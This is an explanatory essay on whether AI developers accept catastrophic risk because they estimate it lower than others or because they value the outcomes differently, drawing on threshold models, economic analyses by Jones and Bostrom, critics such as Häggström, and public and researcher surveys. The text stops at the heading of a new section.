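# Belief gaps and value gaps in how much catastrophic AI risk developers accept

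## Two reasons for accepting a risk of catastrophe

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the people who run or work at these companies think AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and irreversible loss, yet they keep building it. There are two main explanations. A developer may think a catastrophe is much less likely than other people do, which is a belief gap. Or a developer may agree with other people about the likelihood but accept a risk that those people would refuse, which is a value gap.

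Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, drew roughly this contrast between the two companies. At OpenAI, Coxon wrote, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes well but race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. This is one man's impression, and his view of Anthropic rests on four months' employment there, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also fits the two explanations only loosely. Someone who has not internalized the stakes may underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, or may accept the probability but have little sense of how bad the event would be. The motive Coxon attributes to Anthropic concerns rivals, who can give even a cautious developer a reason to build. Separating these explanations requires knowing the probability a person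 assigns to catastrophe, the highest probability that person would accept, and a rule that connects the two.

### Probability, p(doom) and expected value

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity to count. Any probability for it must therefore be subjective, meaning a number between 0% and 100% that measures how confident a person is that it will happen. Someone whose subjective probability of catastrophe is 20% is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Two people can study the same evidence and arrive at different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

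A person's p(doom), or risk estimate, is the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. Each estimate combines a person's judgements about how fast AI will advance, how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and how well institutions will cope. Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

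Some of the spread in estimates arises because people are answering different questions. "Doom" may mean literal extinction, or it may include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Speakers also have different periods in mind, which they often leave unstated. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, specified both the outcome and the period when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Someone who gives 5% for extinction by 2036 and someone who gives 20% for any irreversible disaster by 2100 may not disagree at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring civilisation down, similarly argues that without a clear time horizon, endpoint and set of assumptions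 about how people deploy AI, a precise-looking figure can hide large differences between assessments. Two estimates show a belief gap only if they concern the same event, over the same period, under the same assumptions.

The probability of an outcome isn't enough to decide what to do. Most people will leave the umbrella at home if the chance of rain is 1%, but almost nobody will board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Expected value also accounts for how good or bad each outcome would be. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be a thousandth of the world's population, or over eight million. This figure is an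 average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In any one of those futures, the mathematicians' work either prevents extinction or doesn't.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that a developer can build or not build. Not building changes nothing, and its value is zero. Building leads to one of two outcomes. With probability 1 − p the technology turns out well and yields a benefit of size B. With probability p it causes a catastrophe, a loss of size L. The expected value of building is then

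(1 − p)B − pL

and building beats not building when this is greater than zero, which means when (1 − p)B is greater than pL. Adding pL + pB to... both sides is unnecessary if one collects the terms that contain p: B must be greater than p(B + L). Dividing by B + L gives the rule:

build when p < B/(B + L)

The right-hand side is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still choose to build. It does not contain p, the probability of catastrophe, so it depends only on how the person values the two outcomes.

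If B = 1 and L = 9, the catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At that probability, the expected benefit equals the expected loss, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so B = 100 and L = 900 also give 10%. The threshold is 1% for someone who thinks the loss is 99 times as large as the benefit, and 50% for someone who thinks they are equal.

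Medicine has long had a similar rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe Pauker and Kassirer's version, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Treatment gives a patient with the disease a net benefit B and a patient without it a net harm H. Expected value favours treatment once the probability of disease exceeds H/(B + H). The algebra is the same for an AI developer, except that the developer acts below the threshold instead of above it, because the developer's probability is the chance that acting does harm rather than the chance that it helps.

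Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a particular patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Two patients with the same test results and the same available drug can then have different thresholds and both be rational. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that calculated thresholds often differ from the ones people act on. The same caution applies to AI developers, who may have a highest acceptable probability of catastrophe without ever having put numbers on B and L. The formula then describes their attitude but is not its cause.

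They also warn that in some medical problems the outcome that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, so an analyst can count it twice, once in the probability and again in the value. The same mistake can happen with AI if someone widens "doom" to include disasters milder than extinction. This raises p but lowers the average loss, so they can't keep using the value of L for extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the expected loss as the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if the event occurs. To estimate that average loss, someone has to choose which consequences count, how much they count, and how to treat their distribution among people.

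The rule is deliberately simple. Its most doubtful part is that it assigns zero to not building. If a rival would build the same system anyway, the choice should depend on the added risk, which is how much one developer's decision raises the chance of catastrophe, rather than on the total risk.

### The same decision from two different gaps

Suppose the people in the comparison group estimate the risk at 20% and hold the values of the first example, B = 1 and L = 9. Their threshold is 10%, so they would not build. A developer who shares their values but estimates the risk at 2% would build. There is a belief gap because the developer's risk estimate is lower than the comparison group's.

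Another developer agrees that the risk is 20%, but for it B = 3 and L = 7. Its threshold is 3/(3 + 7), or 30%, so it builds too. This developer shows a value gap because its acceptable-risk threshold is higher than the comparison group's. The table adds a developer with a smaller gap of each kind.

| | Risk estimate | B and L | Threshold | Expected value of building | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
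| Comparison group | 20% | 1 and 9 | 10% | −1.0 | Do not build |
| Belief gap only | 2% | 1 and 9 | 10% | +0.8 | Build |
| Value gap only | 20% | 3 and 7 | 30% | +1.0 | Build |
| Both gaps | 15% | 1.8 and 8.2 | 18% | +0.3 | Build |

Each party measures value on its own scale, so only the plus or minus sign in the fifth column matters. The +1.0 does not mean the developer with the value gap is keener to build than the one with the belief gap.

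### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this threshold the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those questions have answers. Aaronson wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Under the threshold rule, someone with a parameter of 2% considers the loss about 49 times as large as the benefit. Aaronson counted only knowledge as the benefit. Adding cures for diseases or an end to poverty would increase B and therefore raise the threshold.

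Some readers soon mistook Aaronson's threshold of 0.02 for his p(doom), his estimate of the risk, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was "merely" 2%. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalled that he had never said how likely he thought a catastrophe was. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, which happened to match his threshold. Comparing the two numbers therefore doesn't settle whether to proceed. But he thought the same race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, a benefit that his Faust parameter leaves out, and he favoured proceeding with extreme caution.

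One of the first commenters on the original post kept the two numbers apart. This reader took the 2% threshold as given, argued that nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 30%, and called Aaronson's position inconsistent. The objection is to a belief, the estimate he would need in order to support building, rather than to his values.

Both of Aaronson's figures are from 2023. By September 2026, he had written in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he had been wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had been right.

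### Two kinds of value gap

A developer can arrive at a threshold of 30% in more than one way. Suppose it agrees with the comparison group that, added up over everyone, the benefit of success is 1 and the loss from catastrophe is 9. Success would bring its owners and staff money, influence and credit. Extinction would kill them too, but they are a few thousand people among more than eight billion. If the developer gives full weight to the benefit but counts only about a quarter of the loss, 7/3 out of the 9, its threshold is 1/(1 + 7/3), or 30%. This is cost-shifting, a value gap that exists because most of the loss would fall on others.

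A valuation difference is a value gap that exists because the developer weighs the outcomes differently from the comparison group, whoever bears them. Such a developer might value success for everybody at 3, while the group values it at 1, because success might save people now alive who would otherwise die of disease. It might put the loss at 7, while the group puts it at 9, because it gives less weight to people not yet born. The threshold is again 30%, but this developer's calculation includes the whole human population.

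The two reasons would lead to different thresholds if the developer had to bear the entire loss itself. The cost-shifting developer would then weigh the full loss of 9 against its benefit of 1, and its threshold would drop to 10%. The developer with the valuation difference already counted the whole loss, so its threshold would stay at 30%. For extinction this can only be a thought experiment, since nobody would be left to pay or be compensated. Real developers may also mix the two, discounting other people's losses somewhat and valuing success more highly.

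### Gaps relative to whom

Both gaps depend on the comparison group. A developer who estimates the risk at 2% has a belief gap with people who estimate 20%, no gap with colleagues who also estimate 2%, and a gap in the opposite direction with sceptics who estimate 0.1%. So anyone who alleges a gap has to name the group, such as the general public, AI researchers or the staff of another company. Opinions also differ within a company. Coxon wrote that "many" people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, so others there may have.

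Neither term implies that the developer is mistaken or acting in bad faith. The developer's 2% estimate may be more accurate than the group's 20% because the developer has better evidence. With a value gap, it is harder even to say what an error would be, because no measurement can show how many times worse extinction is than success is good. Many people will think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, but "cost-shifting" describes only who would bear the loss, whatever the developer intends. Someone who drives fast through a village shifts risk onto the people walking there without wishing them harm.

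A developer can also have both gaps, as in the last row of the table. It estimates the risk at 15% and has a threshold of 18%, while the comparison group estimates 20% and has a threshold of 10%. The developer builds because its estimate is below its threshold, but it would not build if it adopted either the group's estimate or the group's threshold.

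## How values set the risk a person will accept

The threshold rule takes the benefit of success and the loss from catastrophe as given. Economists have tried to derive them from the trades people already make between money and the risk of dying. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Beliefs and values enter the answer separately, so we can change one, hold the other fixed and see how the risk people accept changes.

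### Growth against extinction

Suppose that consumption per person grows at rate g for as long as people use the AI. If it starts at c₀, then after T years it has reached

c = c₀e^(gT)

Each year of use also brings a constant risk δ of extinction, so the probability that humanity survives T years of use is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Society picks T, the gamble resolves, and the survivors consume c for ever after. Death has a utility of zero. Expected utility is then proportional to

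e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither changes the best choice of T.

Using the AI slightly longer has a cost and a gain. The cost is a further chance δ of losing everything, which is worth δu(c). The gain is g × u′(c)c, where u′(c) is marginal utility, the well-being that one more unit of consumption adds. People should continue while the gain is larger. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the point at which they should stop:

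v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a standard estimate of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. The ratio g/δ is the growth gained per unit of risk, which equals 10 if growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year. Since 6 is less than 10, people should start using the AI, and they should stop once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

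How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as a person gets richer. At γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds as much as all later growth combined.

If today's consumption is set to 1, log utility gives v(c) = 6 + log c. For v to reach 10, log c must rise by 4, which means a 55-fold increase in consumption. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the chance of extinction is 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the cumulative risk is about 4%.

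| Risk aversion | Rise in consumption before stopping (δ = 1%) | Years of use (δ = 1%) | Extinction risk accepted (δ = 1%) | Extinction risk accepted (δ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | None |
| γ = 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% | None |
| γ = 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% | None |

The three people in the δ = 1% columns have the same beliefs about growth and the yearly risk. They also agree on what a year of life is worth today, because Jones adjusts each utility function so that v starts at 6. They differ only in how much they would enjoy being far richer than they are, and this alone moves the risk they accept from 2% to 33%. This is a difference in values, since everyone in the model shares the gains and the danger equally.

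Moving from δ = 1% to δ = 2% changes only a belief. It lowers g/δ to 5, which is below 6, so nobody should start. A person with log utility goes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

The jump looks so abrupt partly because the table has only two risk levels, which Jones calls "completely made up". All three people would use the AI if the yearly risk were below g/v, which is 10%/6 or about 1.7%, and none would use it above that. At 1.5% a year, someone with log utility would still use the AI for nearly seven years and accept a cumulative risk of about 10%. Risk aversion affects how long people use the AI but not whether they start, which depends on the value of life today.

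### Why longer lives count for more than riches

The 33% in the table is the risk that builds up by the best stopping date, which is not quite an acceptable-risk threshold for a single yes-or-no decision. A second model in the same paper supplies one. Here AI arrives once. With probability δ it kills everyone immediately. Otherwise growth rises from 2% a year to 10%, and in some versions the death rate also halves, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If U₀ is expected well-being without AI and U₁ is expected well-being after a success, the break-even risk is

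δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

This is the threshold rule in another form. The loss L is U₀, the future that extinction would take away, and the benefit B is the improvement, U₁ − U₀. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
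| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone with γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises the threshold by only about two percentage points, whereas halving the death rate raises it by 24. Wealth adds little because this person's well-being has a ceiling. On the scale that gives v = 6, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. Unlimited wealth therefore raises the value of a year by a sixth, and ordinary growth would have provided part of that gain anyway.

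The ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because each one adds a full year of well-being. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. In the model, discounting and mortality together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year without AI, and by 1.5% a year once AI has halved the death rate. This slower decline makes the expected stock of well-being a third larger, which by itself would justify an extinction risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%.

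A person's threshold depends partly on what they expect AI to achieve if it succeeds, though not on how likely they think catastrophe is. Two people with γ = 2 and the same concern for the future can have thresholds of 29% and 4.9% because only the first expects AI to lengthen lives. This is still a value gap, since the term is defined as a difference in thresholds, but evidence about medicine could close it, whereas no evidence could settle a disagreement about γ.

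Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the threshold. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the threshold for γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones discounts the future less, because the future that extinction would destroy is now worth more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the threshold from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too and their extra years now count for more.

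All these figures depend on valuing a year of life at six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use similar utility functions without that anchor and get far more extreme results. With AI-driven growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, they find that a planner with log utility would tolerate a 45% chance of immediate extinction. At γ = 1.5 the figure is 0.28% (their text has 0.0028%, apparently a slip in converting the 0.0028 in their table), and at γ = 2 it is about 0.001%. These results imply that today's consumption in their model is roughly 47,000 times subsistence, so at γ = 2 a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. People who take dangerous jobs for better pay don't behave as if that were true. Jones's thresholds of 2% to 5% are more believable for people with this degree of risk aversion, but in both models, moving from log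 utility to a more cautious utility function drastically lowers the tolerable risk.

In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones said that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing than the average person to take these gambles. Growiec and Prettner write that the public appearances and careers of lab chief executives suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Neither claim rests on a measurement of anyone's γ. The model predicts that wealth on its own would make people more cautious, because v(c) rises with consumption. A rich person has a comfortable life to lose and gains less from extra money than a poor person does. So if wealthy founders do accept more risk than the public, something besides their wealth must explain it, such as an unusually low γ, a more optimistic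 forecast of what AI will do for everyone, or private rewards like fame and influence that the model leaves out.

### The interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at much higher thresholds by focusing on longer lives. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom's earlier writing did much to establish human extinction as a subject of research, mostly by stressing how many people might live in the future. The 2026 paper instead adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist.

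From that perspective, Bostrom argues, building superintelligence is more like having bypass surgery for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient that day, but if it succeeds, it brings many healthy years. Without it, the patient faces a small but growing risk of death every day and will probably die within months. Bostrom compares humanity to this patient because about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine changes radically.

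The simplest version of the argument takes one line. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

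(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. In the terms of the threshold rule, the loss is 40 years and the benefit is the other 1,360.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give 33%. Discounting matters almost as much. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and death rates are constant at 1/40 a year now and 1/1,400 after a success, the break-even risk is 1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03)/(1/40 + 0.03), or about 44%. More than half of the original 97% therefore depended on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If life after a success would also be twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%.

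Bostrom treats the choice between launching now and never launching as a starting point, and spends most of the paper on when to launch. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The launch date that maximizes expected life-years, without discounting, is then about nine years away, when the risk has fallen to 32%. After that, another year of waiting loses more expected life-years to ordinary deaths than it gains from extra safety. Long delays are best when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, so it is better to launch soon or, if the risk is high enough, never.

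Later versions add discounting, a better quality of life after success, and diminishing returns to extra years, since few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Bostrom then divides the wait into the years before the technology exists and a pause between having it and deploying it. Researchers should learn fastest at the start of the pause, because they can then study the real system. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, it is better to choose the deployment date based on their results than to fix it in advance. The tests in the model are crude, though, and usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

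The best launch date also varies from person to person. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a later one, so Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours moving sooner. He acknowledges in a footnote that some people may have private reasons to hurry, including "glory, profit, influence". His calculations leave these reasons out. They describe what would be good for the average living person, so they can't show whether a particular developer is acting for that person's benefit.

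### What the life-years leave out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, one of the sharpest critics, agrees in *Full speed ahead!* that aligned superintelligence would probably extend lives enormously, but he objects to everything the calculation ignores, beginning with future generations. Leaving them out affects both the size of the loss and how the risk can be interpreted. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live very long lives. One online critic argued that the second bargain is plainly horrific and that the first is even worse, since it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in the growth model, where a 10% chance of extinction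 counts the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people feel that the two differ.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that the more complicated models exist to bring in other considerations. This is a fair correction, because a break-even point for life expectancy is an acceptable-risk threshold only for someone who cares about nothing else. But the critic pointed out that launching at high risk is often optimal in those models too, as in the 32% example above. The critic also tested what would happen if people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In that example, the launch moves from about year nine to about year 22, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to roughly 16%.

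Bostrom also wrote that the person-affecting view need not be correct overall, and that it is worth working out what one component of a more complicated ethics implies. Häggström had anticipated this defence and called the paper's statement of its scope "a kind of deniability clause", arguing that researchers are responsible for which half of an analysis they publish first. The abstract states this restriction, but the line about surgery, which is much easier to remember, omits it.

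A second objection concerns what living people want for themselves. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person, offered a life of a thousand years, would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Online critics added that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of life-years leaves all of this out. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for their view. About two thirds of the people it surveyed in the United States and China said that extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The person-affecting calculation leaves out the first two. Defenders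 of Bostrom's approach replied that behaviour suggests otherwise, since birth rates are falling and governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant ones. That behaviour shows that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but they may still give them some.

Critics also questioned the two outcomes being compared. A bad launch might lead to something worse than death if it could leave people alive under permanent domination. Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, in which case the heart patient has other treatments to wait for. Bostrom considers such medical progress and finds that a fall in ordinary mortality would justify longer waits, sometimes much longer for people who discount the future only slightly. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

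Lack of consent is a separate objection, which would stand even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening bridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model has asked almost none of the eight billion people it might kill. Surgeons ask patients for consent before operating, but Häggström concedes that medical consent doesn't transfer neatly to large projects, because nothing would get built if everyone had a veto, and otherwise some people would bear a risk they refused. He instead proposes democratic approval by well-informed voters, and in the reply to Bostrom he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's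 population.

Häggström also shows why anyone who sets a risk threshold needs to specify what it covers. A company might apply Scott Aaronson's 2% threshold to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A person who would accept a 2% risk for the whole development of AI can allow each release only a small fraction of that.

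### What the public would tolerate

To identify a value gap, we have to compare developers with another group. The obvious choice is the public, whose lives are also at stake. Most polls are little help because they don't separate people's values from their beliefs. In a survey described by Charles Lyons-Jones of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% of Australians said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, 12 points more than in 2024. Someone might give that answer because they think disaster is likely, would refuse even a small risk, or expect little benefit from AI.

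A question that states the probability measures values better. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Since the question fixes both the risk and the reward, respondents' own forecasts about AI should not affect their answers unless they disbelieve the premise. Bostrom's simple formula gives a break-even risk of 33% for 20 extra years of life alone, about 30 times the risk that half the respondents refused even with climate change solved as well.

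The answers about delay are just as far apart. In the same survey, 80% supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. On Bostrom's original assumptions, launching at a 5% risk gives people now alive an average of 1,330 more years. Waiting a decade gives them about 1,090, because more than a fifth of them would die before the launch. Most respondents either don't believe in lives of 1,400 years or don't choose by adding up years. The survey doesn't show which, but the difference hardly matters for finding their threshold.

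People find it hard to put a number on the risk they would accept, and their answers shift with the wording. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% when respondents had first considered the same question about a city of one million people. Those who gave the lower answers were no more likely to put extinction ahead of health care or education when asked to choose. The question was about priorities rather than acceptable risk, but it asked for the same kind of number. The Australian result is therefore better evidence that many people's thresholds are low than that the median is exactly 1%. The other half of the Australian sample would accept a risk of 1%, and perhaps considerably more.

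Noetel puts AI researchers' and company chief executives' estimates of the risk at between 2% and 25%. Anyone at the upper end of that range who thinks building AI is worthwhile for its benefits alone would accept a much higher risk than half the Australians surveyed would.

### Limits in other industries

The survey also found that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight, so a person who flew every day would, on average, die in a crash after about 80,000 years. The headline claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier seems to compare average deaths. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, roughly the number who would die if five Dreamliners crashed every day.

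However, the deaths are distributed differently. Airlines actually lose about 150 passengers a year, and investigators learn from every crash. The AI figure is an average over many futures in which nobody dies and a few in which vast numbers do, with perhaps no one left to investigate. Also, the one in 30 million is the safety level the airline industry has achieved over decades, and passengers might accept a higher risk or demand a lower one.

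Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI companies to show that the annual risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, which he describes as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. If losing control killed all eight billion people, a risk at that limit would equal an average of 80 deaths a year, about half of aviation's toll. General risk standards are much looser, but the risks that some developers estimate still exceed them. According to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, in the trade publication IDM, many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally make mitigation mandatory.

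Such limits make it hard to argue that a risk of several per cent is normal for a modern industry. They can't fix the right threshold for AI, because a threshold depends on the benefit as well as the loss. A reactor produces electricity, which other power stations could also supply, so someone who expects AI to end disease can consistently demand a risk limit of one in a hundred million for a reactor and accept far more risk from AI. A numerical limit is also harder to apply to AI. An engineer can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI risk assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. Governments have no agreed threshold either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear which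 thresholds would be appropriate.

### The first atomic test

The closest precedent for a limit on risking everyone's lives comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, is said to have decided to stop the work if the chance of this exceeded about three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the first nuclear test, based on an interview with Compton. Because it relies on his recollection, it is weak evidence that the project applied a numerical limit at the time.

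Häggström recounts that three physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found it very unlikely. But they ended their report, dated 1946, by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test had gone ahead in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge of the test did not know this for certain at the time.

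If Buck's account is accurate, Compton's threshold of three in a million was several thousand times lower than Aaronson's 2%. Under the threshold rule, Compton treated the loss as more than 300,000 times as large as the benefit, and Aaronson treated it as 49 times as large. Some of that difference may come from the benefit each man was considering. Compton's was a weapon in a war against enemies who might build it first, while Aaronson's was the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

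## How developers' estimates of the risk can fall below other people's

Belief gaps depend heavily on which group developers are compared with, because informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### What AI researchers estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted took part. Each respondent answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

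| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% put the probability at 10% or more.

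The last row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme example where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave far lower numbers after seeing examples of other unlikely events.

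The median risk estimates stayed at 5% and 10% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. This also suggests that many of the estimates are rough guesses, since people who had derived theirs from a detailed model of AI progress would probably have changed them.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions adopt an "AI-doomer" perspective. Critics have also suspected that worried researchers were more eager to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who answered any question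 reached the end, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the worry about who responded but a weaker one to Dietterich, since everyone who took part read questions written from the same perspective.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, without asking for probabilities. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, while 11% concerned malicious use, and 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction has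 a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Only the probability matters for a belief gap. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so researchers may now think differently.

### When a catastrophe means a million deaths

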